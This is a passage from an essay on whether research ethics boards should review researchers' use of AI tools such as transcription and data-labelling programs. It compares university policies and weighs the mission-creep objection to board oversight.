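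AI could also have helped, because a program that can search decades of old journals might find a report that a hurried person would miss. But it might also misreport what it finds. WHO cites a study in which language models summarising a simple set of facts added something false between 3% and 27% of the time. Models have improved since WHO published that guidance in January 2024, but a single false reassurance about a drug's safety could still cause harm.

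Omissions are harder to catch. Researchers reviewing a large literature can have AI sort summaries of papers into those worth reading and those to discard. Someone will read any irrelevant paper the program keeps and throw it out, but if the program discards the only report that a drug damages the lungs, nobody will know. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. If 50 papers out of 10,000 are relevant, a program that discarded all 10,000 would be right 99.5% of the time. The useful measure is the share of relevant papers that the program keeps, and a board could reasonably ask for it in a drug trial.

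Transcription errors can also harm participants. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine". The sentence still reads normally, and a dentist who relied on it could pull the wrong tooth. In Nolan and Burke's consultations, the program mistranscribed medical terms such as "angina" and the names of heart drugs. If researchers used transcripts like these to screen people for a trial, they might enrol someone whose medicine made the trial dangerous for them.

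In all these cases, someone uses the AI's output to decide what to do to a participant. By contrast, the false result in the survey of 2,000 nurses could mislead hospitals and waste money, but the nurses who answered are no worse off than if the analysis had been right. A US board also could not count a hospital's bad policy against the study, because the Common Rule excludes long-range effects.

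Misquotation falls in between. If the article misquotes N17 as saying that she didn't report the error, most readers are only slightly misled, but N17 may recognise herself, and her former colleagues may recognise her too. Accuracy here is a matter of protecting a participant. The researcher can easily check it by listening again to every passage she plans to quote, preferably before she rereads the transcript.

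### What a board could find out beforehand

The third premise is that a board can detect unsound analysis before a study starts. WHO thinks boards need four kinds of information about an AI research tool:

- what the researchers will use it for, and how risky or novel that use is;
- whether it suits the study, given its limitations;
- whether they have reduced risks such as bias, or whether the benefits justify those that remain;
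- how they will tell others about its limitations.

If the documents are inadequate, a board may ask for more. WHO would adjust the requirements to the tool. A simple program that copies data from a public website might need no testing, while one that generates synthetic patient records would need a lot. WHO also wants boards to account for the risks of using generative AI to analyse and summarise results.

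These questions are sensible when an error could harm someone in the study, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a set of AI labels will lead to a false conclusion. Baumann and colleagues tried to predict that from the task, the model, its accuracy, the style of the instructions and the results themselves. Together, these explained only about 15% of the variation. The most informative factor was whether the human labels showed a real difference, which a researcher who uses AI labels doesn't yet know. A board would have even less information. In the nursing survey, it would read that the program was 96% accurate and have no reason to suspect a problem with the night nurses' answers.

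Boards can still ask for a plan. A researcher can name her model and instructions in advance, promise to report every version she tries, and have people label a sample from each group she intends to compare. Baumann and colleagues recommend the first two steps, and Yang and Wang suggest repeating the analysis with several strong models. None of this has to go to an ethics board, though, because a researcher can register her plan publicly and the journal can hold her to it.

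Critics of board review add that peer reviewers and statisticians are better judges of methods. They know the field and can see the results, while boards often lack the technical expertise. In Canada, boards review the ethics of a study's methods but are not required to decide whether a better method exists. The critics are right that specialists are better placed to judge methods, but specialists have not been especially vigilant. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label social science data. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and more than half of the 85 did not discuss checking the model's work. Only a handful mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions. That is a good reason to improve peer review, but it gives no reason to think that ethics boards would do better.

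Supporters of board review can also point to timing. Peer reviewers see a study after it has ended, too late to protect the people in it. Only a check beforehand could have helped Ellen Roche. The delay usually matters much less for an error of analysis. If a reviewer doubts the nursing survey, the researcher can label the answers again with another model or by hand, without involving the nurses.

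A researcher can check transcripts for errors only if she still has the recordings. To protect participants' privacy, a board may require her to erase the recordings as soon as she has transcripts, and after that nobody can find out whether a participant said "did" or "didn't". If a board wants recordings erased early, it should ask who will check the transcripts against them first.

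## What universities now require of researchers who use AI

Many universities now want ethics boards to know when a researcher is using an AI tool, whether or not the boards can judge how well it works. Report on Research Compliance (2024), a newsletter for compliance staff, described institutions as following "a kind of DIY strategy" because neither the federal government nor the states had issued guidance. The resulting rules differ mainly in which uses of AI researchers must report.

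### Rules that cover any use

The University of Wisconsin–Madison has one of the broadest rules. In guidance from July 2026, it tells researchers to describe "any use of AI in a research study" in their application or protocol and to wait for the board's approval before they start. Taken literally, this would include asking a chatbot to shorten the title of an interview guide. The university probably meant more substantial uses, since the rest of the guidance is about transcription, data analysis and other processing. The rule also doesn't cover studies that never go to the board, such as a literature review, because they have no application in which to describe the AI use.

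At Carleton University in Ottawa, the *Preliminary Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Research* (June 2024) requires researchers to disclose AI use "at any stage of the research, including in data analysis", in the consent form as well as the application. If AI had summarised the literature on resignations before the researcher met any nurses, all forty would have to read about it. None of them would need that information to decide whether to be interviewed. A more useful requirement is that researchers must say if the AI uses participants' data for any other purpose or to benefit its owners. That would cover a company that trains its models on transcripts.

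Northeastern University in Boston asks researchers to submit a separate form whenever a study with human participants involves AI, even if the study is exempt (*New Form*, 2025). Examples include AI transcription, chatbots and AI-generated images. The university introduced the form as a pilot in September 2025. It says the form "does not change any expectations related to review" and only gets the right information to the board at the start.

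That is a modest aim, but it has an odd effect on a study like the nursing one. If the interviews are exempt on condition that a reviewer checks privacy, that reviewer would now also read about the transcription program's bias and invented text, but would have no clear duty to act on either.

### Rules that depend on what the AI does

The University of Michigan requires details about only some uses of AI. Its board's application has included questions about AI since May 2026, according to the university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. Researchers who use AI only for supporting tasks, such as drafting documents or writing up meetings, tick the same box as those who use none. If AI deals with participants, analyses research data or produces something that shapes the study, researchers must name the tool and describe what data go into it, what comes out and who else receives them. The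 same requirements apply to exempt studies.

Michigan defines AI very broadly, though. Its examples include causal inference, which means estimating the effect of an intervention, and if/then rules for screening. Researchers used both long before chatbots became a concern, so a careful researcher might report even a spreadsheet formula as AI.

Under guidance from May 2025, NC State University regulates AI that interacts with participants, treats them or changes their surroundings, and AI that analyses identifiable data about them or generates information about an individual. In one of its examples, a researcher who trains an AI system on public videos of people lifting weights needs no approval, but one who invites people in and films them does. Using AI to help design a study needs no review, and the application for the finished study needs only "minimal information" about the AI. Carleton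 requires researchers who use AI this way to mention it in the consent form.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026) similarly requires researchers to tell the board when they use or test AI with participants or their data. It also requires them to document and disclose AI use "in all aspects of a research process", but doesn't tie that broader duty to the board.

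Australia has gone furthest in directly addressing AI as a research instrument as well as an object of study. The National Health and Medical Research Council's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* applies "whether or not AI is the subject of the research". The guide, which Southern Cross University has on its website, is undated but refers to international work current as of 2023. Researchers whose use of AI is "non-routine" answer eight questions on matters such as third parties' access to data, validation and human oversight. Routine uses, such as AI built into email or a search engine, need no answers, and the council leaves concerns about them to institutions as research integrity matters.

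The boundary between routine and non-routine uses is awkward. Reviewing literature with AI counts as non-routine, so a researcher who asks a chatbot a question would have to fill in the questionnaire, while one who reads the AI summary above her search results would not. The council expects uses to move from one category to the other, perhaps from month to month. It also warns committees against using the guide to review AI development or testing that would not otherwise count as human research, so the guide adds questions to existing reviews but does not bring more studies under review.

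### Leaving it to the researcher

Newcastle University in England does not ask about AI in its ethics review. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Research Ethics*, from May 2025, says that the use of AI is "not prescribed" in the university's ethics policy or review process, but that this may change. It doesn't seem to have changed by mid-2026, when the university's *Ethics Forms and Processes* listed six areas of screening questions: animals, health and social care, human participants, data, environment and international work. A plan to upload interviews to an AI tool could still come up under participants or data, but only if the researcher thinks to mention it.

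The University of Cape Town's *Guidelines and recommendations for the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools* (2025) has the widest scope of these rules, as it applies to all the university's researchers, including those whose work has no participants. It is also the weakest, because it creates no approval step. The university's senate ethics committee sorted uses of AI at each stage of research into high, medium and low risk, with the advice "Stop, do not proceed", "Proceed with caution" and "Go, slowly" respectively. Putting identifiable interview data into a public chatbot without consent is high risk, and so is relying on an AI literature review without checking the references. Ethics boards are badly placed to catch unchecked references, and Cape Town deals with them by giving advice.

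Most of the other rules apply only to studies that already go to a board. Pennsylvania's general duty to document AI use covers more research but does not require review. The clearest case of a university requiring board review of new studies because they use AI is still the University of Washington's policy on de-identified medical data, where the requirement depends on where the data go.

### Tools, data and checks

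In *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, San Diego State University tells researchers to use only AI platforms that it licenses, such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and not to enter health information, students' grades, or names linked to other identifying details into any of them. The page is undated, but an earlier version, *Guidance on the Use of AI in Human Subjects Research*, appears to come from December 2025.

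Lists of AI products quickly become outdated. San Diego State allows Gemini but names Bard, Gemini's former name, among the public tools that researchers must not use for sensitive data without special agreements.

At several universities, computing staff rather than the ethics board decide whether researchers may use a tool. UW–Madison has approved Zoom and Webex for AI transcription, and a team that wants to use another tool must check whether that tool needs a cybersecurity review. NC State requires a security assessment of every AI tool, however harmless the data. Giving this job to a security office makes sense because it can examine a tool once for hundreds of studies. Newcastle provides no AI tools and expects researchers to choose and pay for their own, though in 2025 its security team was satisfied with Copilot in Microsoft's browser.

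Some rules also restrict what researchers may upload to a tool. UW–La Crosse's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Human Subjects Research*, a tip sheet from August 2025, advises limiting AI's access to demographic details that could identify someone, and restricting its access to genetic data or recordings about illegal topics much more tightly. Frostburg State University's *Generative AI Use Policy* allows generative AI in data analysis only in situations the board has approved, typically those where researchers upload only anonymous and de-identified answers. In Australia, the council points out that sending participants' data to a company such as OpenAI may count as disclosing it abroad under the Privacy Act 1988, which can require consent. Running a model on the researcher's own hardware may avoid the problem.

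Boards also ask about accuracy, though some of their requirements are more realistic than others. San Diego State requires every application that involves AI to explain how staff will check the results, include a statement on bias and set out a plan for monitoring the AI's performance, which is a lot to ask of somebody transcribing a dozen interviews. Michigan asks for such details "when applicable". One of its questions, whether the AI may perform differently across the groups in the study, is unusually good. A researcher who had tested her program separately on day nurses and night nurses, with a large enough sample, could have found the false difference before publishing it. The Australian guide accepts that researchers who use a language model for analysis may be unable to answer some questions, such as what data it was trained on.

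### What participants must be told

The University of Colorado Colorado Springs has the most practical rule on consent. Its *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (8 June 2026) lists what to tell people if AI will transcribe their interviews: where the recordings are stored, for how long, how they are protected, and whether anyone will train future models on them. A participant could read that in half a minute. The university's rule on questionnaires is less sensible. It wants researchers to inform participants if AI "created study measures", so a researcher whose chatbot drafted the interview questions would have to say so, even if she had rewritten half of them.

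Pennsylvania's consent forms must cover AI's risks and limitations and whether people can "decline participation". Anyone may decline to take part in research, so people learn little from that last item. They would want to know whether they can take part without the AI.

UW–La Crosse provides sample wording for a study that uses ChatGPT to find themes in survey answers. Participants learn that the researcher will remove identifying details first, that nobody can withdraw individual answers afterwards, and that others may use the answers "in ways we cannot predict". Researchers who don't know what a tool does with data should say that as well. Such disclosure is honest but does not protect participants, so a researcher who has to make it would often do better to choose another tool.

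NC State wants the form to explain how the AI was trained, or say that this is unknown, and to link to the tool's privacy terms. It also forbids AI to obtain consent by itself. A trained member of the research team must be present unless the study is exempt or the board has waived consent. That rule would have prevented families from joining the genetics study by chatbot in the evening.

The table sets out the main rules side by side.

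| University or body | Date | What triggers the rule | What the board must learn | What participants must learn | Who approves the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW–Madison | July 2026 | Any use in a study | How the study uses AI | No wording given | University list; cybersecurity staff for other tools |
| UCCS | June 2026 | AI that deals with participants or their identifiable data, creates measures or adds risk | Not covered | Tool, role, privacy risks, training; storage of recordings | University list |
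| University of Michigan | Questions since May 2026 | AI that deals with participants, analyses data or shapes the study | Tool, role, data flows, risks | Role, risks, training, outside access, withdrawal | University IT; security staff advise on outside tools |
| University of Pennsylvania | 2026 | AI used with participants or their data | The use or testing of AI | Use, risks, limits, whether they can decline | Not covered |
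| Northeastern University | September 2025 | Any AI in research with participants | Separate form, including bias and errors | Researcher explains her own plan | Not covered |
| UW–La Crosse | August 2025 | Generative AI that handles identifiable data or deals with participants | No list given | Role, data, later use, removal | Researcher checks the terms |
| University of Cape Town | June 2025 | All research use of generative AI | Nothing | Use of identifiable data in public tools | Researcher |
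| Newcastle University | May 2025 | None | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Researcher |
| NC State University | May 2025 | AI that affects participants or handles identifiable data about them | Tool, data, limits, monitoring | How it works, training, risks, storage | Security assessment and data stewards |
| Carleton University | June 2024 | Any use at any stage | Use, risks, other uses of data | The same | Not covered |
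| San Diego State University | Undated | Any AI in a study before the board | Tool, data, checks, bias, monitoring | Use, risks, limits on withdrawal | University licence |
| NHMRC | Undated | Any non-routine use | Eight questions | Researcher explains her own plan | Not covered |

### Adding AI after approval

Researchers often don't know at the start of a study which tools they will use. The nursing researcher, for example, might type up her first ten interviews, find the work unbearable, and hear about a transcription program from a colleague.

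At Michigan, a researcher must get the board's approval before changing how a study uses AI. UW–Madison's rule has the same result. Both rules are mostly the ordinary American requirement that researchers get approval before changing a study, applied to AI.

Northeastern's answer is less clear if her study is exempt. Northeastern University's *Modifications to IRB protocols* (2023), in its August 2025 version, lets researchers change exempt studies without submitting the changes, as long as the studies stay within their exemption and the risk stays minimal. She must submit any change that "could affect risks to participants", and she has to judge that herself. The instructions for the AI form, published a few weeks later, tell researchers to send it in when they add AI to existing studies, and make no exception for exempt ones. A researcher who had read only the older document could reasonably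 think she had nothing to report, but the safe course is to send the form.

At Newcastle she would email the research policy team. If they considered the change low risk, they would amend her original form and she could carry on. Otherwise they would refer it to her faculty. Newcastle can therefore review a new AI tool, but only if she regards it as a change to the project rather than just a faster way to type.

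A supplier can also add AI to software that a board has already accepted. NC State's security assessment covers existing tools with new AI features, but few of the other rules mention them. If a video-call program starts sending recordings to an AI company after an update, the researcher may not realize that she needs to submit an amendment to the board, because she has changed nothing herself.

### Whether researchers tell their boards

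The most direct evidence is from 2023, before most of these rules existed. For *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and interviewed 16. They report, without giving a count, that most saw no need to tell their ethics board that they used language models, partly because they thought of the models as everyday tools. Some considered their use too minor to mention, and others had not expected to use a model when they applied. Those who did tell the board argued that the risk was minimal because participants would encounter harmful content in daily life anyway.

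This was probably less serious than it looks. The most common uses in the survey were writing papers (25 people) and designing studies (24), which Michigan and NC State would ask little about even now. But 14 people had used models to collect data and 13 to analyse it, and many interviewees worried about participants' transcripts and recordings. The sample was recruited through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so it can't show how common nondisclosure was across the field.

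Newer surveys cover disclosure to readers rather than to ethics boards. In *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) report that digital humanities scholars thought it important to disclose generative AI use but seldom did so. Most wanted institutions to set the rules instead of leaving the choice to individuals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists, who considered disclosure more necessary for research design and analysis than for writing. They too disclosed less than they expected of researchers. A board's form may have a question about AI that researchers must answer, and a journal article may not, so researchers who don't tell readers may still tell boards.

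*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva et al., 2026) reviewed 42 health studies that had used generative AI in qualitative analysis. The studies reported board approval or exemption, but rarely described consent that covered AI. This is weak evidence that participants weren't told, because articles leave out most of what a consent form contains.

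Some teams do tell participants about the AI. In *Lived experiences of patients using positive airway pressure (PAP) therapy*, a British study of a breathing treatment, patients decide separately whether researchers may put their anonymised transcripts into a language model, so they can give an interview without agreeing to this. A research ethics committee in Hampshire approved the plan. The Chinese study *Refining a Multicomponent Family-Based Health Education Package to Reduce Screen Time* reports that its ethics approval and consent procedures permitted AI to help organise de-identified excerpts, and that the team withheld full transcripts and recordings from the tool. That wording leaves unclear whether the parents were told about the AI or whether the team relied on a general permission to analyse what they said.

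### A ChatGPT study goes through review

Hala Sun, who works on assessment at Michigan State University, wanted to know whether ChatGPT could help find themes in students' answers to course surveys. She was partly testing ChatGPT, so AI was both an object of her study and an instrument. She described the review process in the university's *Navigating the IRB Process for Generative AI Research*, published in February 2025.

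Sun read the AI companies' data policies and opted out of data sharing before she applied. The board still required her to show that the survey answers were not education records protected by federal law, and to get approval from the university's IT risk office for an outside AI tool. Showing that the answers were not protected records was fairly simple, because they were anonymous. To get the IT approval, she filed a help ticket, described the project and her safeguards, and waited.

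Sun rewrote the consent form in response to the IT office's comments. In her draft, she had told students that their responses "may be analyzed using AI-based tools". In the new version, she named ChatGPT and OpenAI and promised not to enter any information that identified anyone. She then revised and resubmitted the application. Sun does not say how long the delay was, but she advises others to start early and expect a longer wait than usual.

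The revision helped the students by telling them which company would receive their answers. The IT office deserves as much credit as the board for that clearer sentence. The final form still had flaws. It quoted OpenAI's encryption standards, which few students probably wanted to know, and clicking "Agree" meant accepting both the survey and ChatGPT, whereas the British patients had a choice.

The form also relied on OpenAI's policy of not training on data from ChatGPT Team, the version Sun planned to use. That policy did not guarantee deletion, since the 2025 order to preserve chats covered Team accounts. The students' protection came from Sun's promise to read every answer first and remove anything that identified a student, an instructor or a course.

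## The objection that boards would exceed their purpose

Critics of ethics boards would see Sun's experience as part of an older pattern. They argue that boards keep taking on work that has little to do with protecting participants, and that AI gives them a reason to take on more. This is usually called scope creep, mission creep or ethics creep.

### Where the complaint comes from

*The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) traces the worry to 1966, when social scientists feared that institutions would apply the new rules as strictly as possible and that committees might become rubber stamps.

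The term "ethics creep" comes from *Ethics Creep* (2004) by Kevin Haggerty, a University of Alberta sociologist who sat on a Canadian board. He described a review system that was expanding to take in new activities and institutions while more intensively regulating the activities it already covered. He traced both changes in the range of projects that boards reviewed, what they counted as harm, how they used consent, and their presumption that participants would stay anonymous.

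Haggerty also compared researchers with journalists, who do the same things under different rules. A reporter could interview the same forty nurses, transcribe the recordings with the same program and publish the result without asking a board. He concluded that as review becomes more formal, following the rules and acting ethically can become different things.

Both processes appear in the new rules on AI. The University of Washington's policy on de-identified medical data expanded review to studies that had not needed approval. Carleton University's rule intensified review. Carleton University's *Jan 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the board had held "some preliminary discussions" about studies that develop AI or use AI tools. By June, the board wanted researchers to disclose AI use at any stage of a study. Carleton University's *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reminded researchers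 of the guidance, which still had the word "preliminary" in its title.

Something similar happened in Britain before AI was an issue. *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* applies Haggerty's two processes to the ethics framework of the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds much of British social science. Under the older version, researchers could skip the committee if they thought a study raised no significant ethical issues. The revised version exempted only studies that relied entirely on data already in the public domain.

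C. K. Gunsalus chaired the committee behind the Illinois White Paper, a University of Illinois report on "mission creep" by US ethics boards, and she and her colleagues made the argument in *Science* in 2006. Illinois News Bureau reported two of her examples. A historian who interviewed participants in the civil rights movement and an English professor who wrote about personal experience both came under investigation for not seeking approval first. Universities had extended the rules to research without federal money, and they tolerated the creep because they feared scandals and lawsuits. Yet surgeons could experiment with new devices, and companies could put their staff through severe "team building" exercises, without such review. Gunsalus thought boards spent too much time on "form over substance", which delayed research and could spoil study designs.

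Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, spent years collecting cases from the social sciences on a blog. One researcher wanted to watch how people learned skills at a computer games company. Her committee asked for written consent from about 250 workers, every delivery person, and any barista who served her when she went for coffee with the workers. The committee gave way after a long correspondence. The anthropologist Scott Atran was less successful when he proposed to interview failed suicide bombers about what had led them to terrorism. His committee held that prisoners could not consent freely and that the interviews could expose bombers still at large to arrest. Schrag argues that committees make such decisions because they apply the standards of medical experiments to work that consists of watching people and talking to them.

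He argues that participants lose too. A committee that insists on anonymity can deny credit to community members who helped carry out the research, and when a board blocks a study, the people who took part have wasted their time. Morshed Mannan, who directs research ethics at Edinburgh Law School, points out in his half of Tapscott's *From Inside Ethics Review Boards* (2026) that the standard signed consent form can even put someone in danger. For a Rohingya refugee, for example, a signature may be a risk.

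These are mostly stories from people who felt wronged, so they can't show how often boards behave this way. Schrag cites a survey of ethnographers in which 8% believed the changes their committees wanted would protect the people they studied, while 32% believed the changes would harm those people. But that survey also covers only the researchers' side.

Critics still make this complaint. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, argued that American boards have entered an era of "hyper-protectionism" and proposed a set of principles called the Mudd Code. In March 2026 a group of academics endorsed the code in the Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026). The code would require boards to name their reviewers, tie each requirement to the principles of the Belmont Report, and stop trying to remove every risk.

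### The argument applied to AI

These critics were not writing about AI tools, but it is easy to extend their complaint:

1. A board has the power to stop research because participants need protection.
2. Many worries about AI concern something else, such as readers whom errors mislead, authors whose work trained the model, the environment, or the reputation of science.
3. When boards control research without that justification, good studies suffer and real risks get less attention.
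4. So boards should not review the use of AI as such.

The objection is to reviewing AI "as such", meaning sending a study to a board, or asking a board to approve a tool, only because the tool is AI. Someone who accepts this objection can still want a board to look at an AI interviewer, because the nurses who talk to it may need protection.

### Do boards protect only participants?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the strictest answer in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007). He finds that every risk mentioned in the US approval criteria is a risk to research subjects. He describes a University of Wisconsin board that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a patient who was dying of liver failure and could not get a human one. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. Hausman thinks the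 board was right to consider only the patient, which it did after receiving assurances that other parties knew about the wider danger.

He has four reasons for keeping third parties out of a board's remit, and all four bear on the authors whose books trained a language model:

- Protecting third parties calls for general policy, and boards don't make policy. Courts and legislatures can decide whether companies may train models on books. A board that refuses one study of nurses settles nothing.
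- Research without participants endangers third parties too. A chemist who uses the same model raises the same worry about authors and never meets a board.
- A board that looks after third parties may do less for participants.
- Participants consent to their risks and third parties usually don't, so the two groups need different standards. A committee that handled both would probably apply one standard to both.

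SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) takes the opposite view. The advisory committee points out that the Common Rule requires researchers to report unexpected problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and that a separate part of the regulations protects the fetus when a pregnant woman joins a study. The Belmont Report mentions risks to families and to society. From 1975 the US government compensated wives, children and grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the Tuskegee study, in which federal doctors observed infected men without treating them.

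SACHRP concludes that boards should consider people outside the study, and it rejects fear of mission creep as a reason to ignore them. But it says the risk to them should be foreseeable, greater than the risks of daily life, and a direct result of the research. It also says a board should rely on another committee where that committee has the expertise.

Of the people AI tools affect, those whom participants talk about are most likely to meet these conditions. N17 accuses her manager, who never consented, of hiding a medication error. If the transcript makes the manager recognisable, the accusation may be identifiable private information, which could make the manager a human subject. Even a board that reads the definition more narrowly could treat the manager as an outsider at direct risk, since a leak would immediately damage the manager's reputation. The board can use its existing powers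 to protect both N17 and her manager by making sure that no company keeps the transcript.

*Trust, friction and the ethics review*, a May 2026 reply to the Academic Freedom Alliance in Research Ethics Review, goes much further than SACHRP. The writer, a member of an Australian university's committee, argues that a board acts for participants, researchers, the institution and its reputation, funders, and a public whose trust future studies will need. The writer accepts many complaints about slow and opaque procedures, but thinks that critics slide from those to a much less careful argument about a board's purpose.

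That is a fair criticism. Atran's committee, for example, raised a real question about whether prisoners can refuse to take part, even if it gave a poor answer. But if a board's purpose includes protecting the university's reputation, its remit covers almost any use of AI that might embarrass the university, including a literature review with invented references. Gunsalus blamed universities' fear of embarrassment for much of the mission creep. A committee can consider public trust without stopping a study just because it threatens that trust.

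### The long-range effects rule

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule excludes the long-range effects of "applying knowledge gained in the research" and gives effects on public policy as an example.

Hausman reads this broadly, as letting boards ignore every harm that comes from a study's findings, even harm to the participants. SACHRP reads it as excluding speculative harms that depend on a chain of later events, but not the direct effects of publishing a result. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider that the study could stigmatise the families as soon as it appears, but not that it could lead the authorities to watch such families more closely.

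If the false result in the survey of 2,000 nurses led hospitals to neglect the night shift, the harm would count as a long-range effect under either reading. But if the AI program's errors made immigrant nurses look more likely to hide mistakes, publication could immediately damage their standing at work. A board that followed SACHRP might ask how the researcher would check such a result before publishing it, if it thought the risk serious enough, while one that followed Hausman would leave the question to the journal.

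The exclusion covers fewer worries about AI than critics might hope. Harm to a novelist whose books trained the model, or from the electricity the model uses, comes from the tool and not from the findings, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Such harms fall outside a US board's remit because the criteria are about risks to subjects. SACHRP's wider approach wouldn't bring them in either, because a company copied the novel before the study began, and sorting forty interviews adds very little to the electricity people use every day.

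Other countries' rules restrict boards less. The Canadian policy seems to have no equivalent of the US exclusion. SACHRP quotes the 2018 edition as recognising that research may harm "participants or others", and that studies in fields such as genetics and sociology can affect whole communities. Australia's national statement requires committees that review animal-to-human transplants to consider close contacts, other non-participants and the chance of a catastrophe, so under those rules the Wisconsin board could not have considered only the patient. The Declaration of Helsinki calls for medical research to minimise possible harm to the environment. A committee that took this as a reason to ask about an AI tool's electricity would also have to ask about freezers and flights, which probably do more environmental damage in most medical studies.

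A Canadian board therefore can't dismiss a worry about AI by citing a rule like the American one, but it can still decide that somebody else should deal with it. The Canadian policy, as Ambrose University quotes it, recognises that activities outside the scope of review may raise ethical issues, and suggests guidance from a person or body "other than an REB" (research ethics board). The passage is about activities that don't count as research, but the idea that a board need not handle every ethical problem applies just as well to the training of language models.

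### Whose worry is it?

Many worries about AI have nothing to do with participants, but a single tool usually raises several worries at once. A transcription error can mislead readers and also attribute a false confession to N17. A company that trains on transcripts may also have trained on novels without permission, and N17 has her own complaint about the transcripts. So a board can't justify ignoring a tool by pointing out that many worries about AI don't involve participants. That point can only help the board decide which questions to ask about the tool.

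To test whether a question falls within its purpose, a board can try to name a participant, or someone else at direct risk, who would be worse off if the question weren't asked. Under this test, a board can clearly ask whether the company will keep the recordings, but not whether it paid the writers whose books it used, however important the answer is.

Some cases are harder to judge. William Osler Health System, a hospital group in Ontario, has a *Guideline on the Use and Disclosure of Generative Artificial Intelligence* for researchers who use AI to write what they submit to its board. It covers protocols, consent forms, renewals and reports. A consent form that leaves out a risk can hurt participants. A chatbot might make that mistake, but so might a researcher, and the board has to read the form carefully whoever wrote it. Knowing that a chatbot helped might prompt a closer look at the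 medical claims. It is hard to see how disclosing that a chatbot tidied up an annual report would benefit participants.

The Academic Freedom Alliance demands that boards tie every requirement to the Belmont principles, which is much the same test. The best-supported questions easily pass it. Telling nurses which company will receive their recordings, for example, is a matter of respect for persons, the principle from which the Belmont Report derives consent. Even a critic who wants much smaller boards has no reason to object when a board asks about this.

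### What creep costs, and what boards catch

The premise about harm has some experimental support. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people often widen a category when examples of it become rare. When blue dots on a screen became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. The researchers also had people act as members of a review board and judge proposals ranging from highly ethical to highly unethical. As the unethical ones became rarer, participants "started to identify innocuous studies as unethical", Daniel Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018).

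If the same thing happens on real boards, a rule that sends them every use of AI could create objections as well as paperwork. A reviewer who has read a hundred harmless transcription plans may start to find fault with the next one. The finding suggests how mission creep might happen, but it doesn't show that it has, because the participants were only acting as reviewers. Real members have colleagues, written criteria and applicants who can respond to objections.

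Boards also disagree with one another. Schrag describes a study in which the chairs of 18 committees received the same proposal and responded very differently. The universities' rules on AI also vary. The nursing researcher would fill in a separate form about AI at Northeastern but answer no questions about it at Newcastle, although her participants would face the same risk at both.

Morris and colleagues report that in 2020 Evan Morris asked Yale's board to approve an amendment because his centre had replaced an old PET scanner, which images chemical activity in the body. A reviewer warned him that he would need another committee's permission if he also meant to replace any MRI scanners, which are quite different machines. Studies that use AI could easily run into the same problem, because the companies behind chatbots may replace the underlying model several times during a long study. If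 each new version needed approval, boards would spend their time on amendments like Morris's. A board would do better to ask for an amendment when the data go to a new company or the terms change.

Demands like these also lead researchers to hide things. Schrag mentions an anthropologist who studied the sexual identities of minors and exaggerated the danger of asking their parents' permission so that her committee would not require it. Most of the researchers Kapania and colleagues surveyed already saw no need to tell their boards about language models. If boards make them report using a model for spelling and summaries, they will have more reason to think the whole question silly, and they may then not report uploading transcripts either.

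Boards do sometimes catch problems, however, and Schrag himself gives an example that involves data. Gilbert Burnham, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, led a survey of deaths in Iraq after the US invasion. He told his board that the team would not collect names, but its forms had a space for them. Because the university had his protocol, it could hold him to it, and it suspended his right to lead research with human participants. A board with a written statement of where the nurses' recordings will go could do the same to a researcher who sent them elsewhere.

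Schrag says he can't think of another such success outside health research, and he puts the burden of proof on those who defend review. *Response to Schrag* (2012) answers that committees can justify themselves by improving ethical practice and reducing wrongdoing. The dispute is hard to settle with figures. Schrag quotes the bioethicist Christine Grady's observation that nobody systematically collects data on the risks of research, so nobody can tell how far boards reduce them. This lack of data weakens both sides' arguments about a long-standing system, but it favours the critics of a new requirement about AI, because anyone who adds a question to a form should be able to say what it is for.

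### Can a board's scope shrink?

Boards' oversight has narrowed at least once, although critics tend to describe mission creep as if it only ever went one way. If it did, that would be a strong reason not to start reviewing these studies. The Illinois White Paper recommended removing some activities, such as journalism and oral history, from board oversight entirely. Five years later Gunsalus told Relias Media's *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* that the debate had advanced but that solutions remained elusive. In 2011 the US government proposed reforms, partly because it thought over-regulating social research could distract attention from the few studies that threaten people. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule then excluded journalism and oral history from its definition of research. Canada had already revised its policy in 2010, partly in response to similar complaints.

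This is some comfort, but it took more than a decade and didn't satisfy the critics. Morris and colleagues wrote their complaint more than six years after researchers had to start following the revised rule. One reason is that universities can require more than the regulations do. By 2006 at least 174 institutions had formally declined to extend their federal commitments to research without federal money. Yet Rutgers University's board, according to Morris and colleagues, still tells social scientists without federal money to stop before recruiting more people than planned.

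Nearly all the rules on AI come from universities too. A university can quickly drop a question from its form without waiting for a federal agency, but no one has much reason to propose it, since an official who removes a safeguard takes the blame if something goes wrong. A board could address this by giving its AI questions an expiry date. A question would lapse after two years if no answer to it had changed a decision or a consent form, unless somebody made a case for keeping it.

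### A spreadsheet, a human coder and an AI

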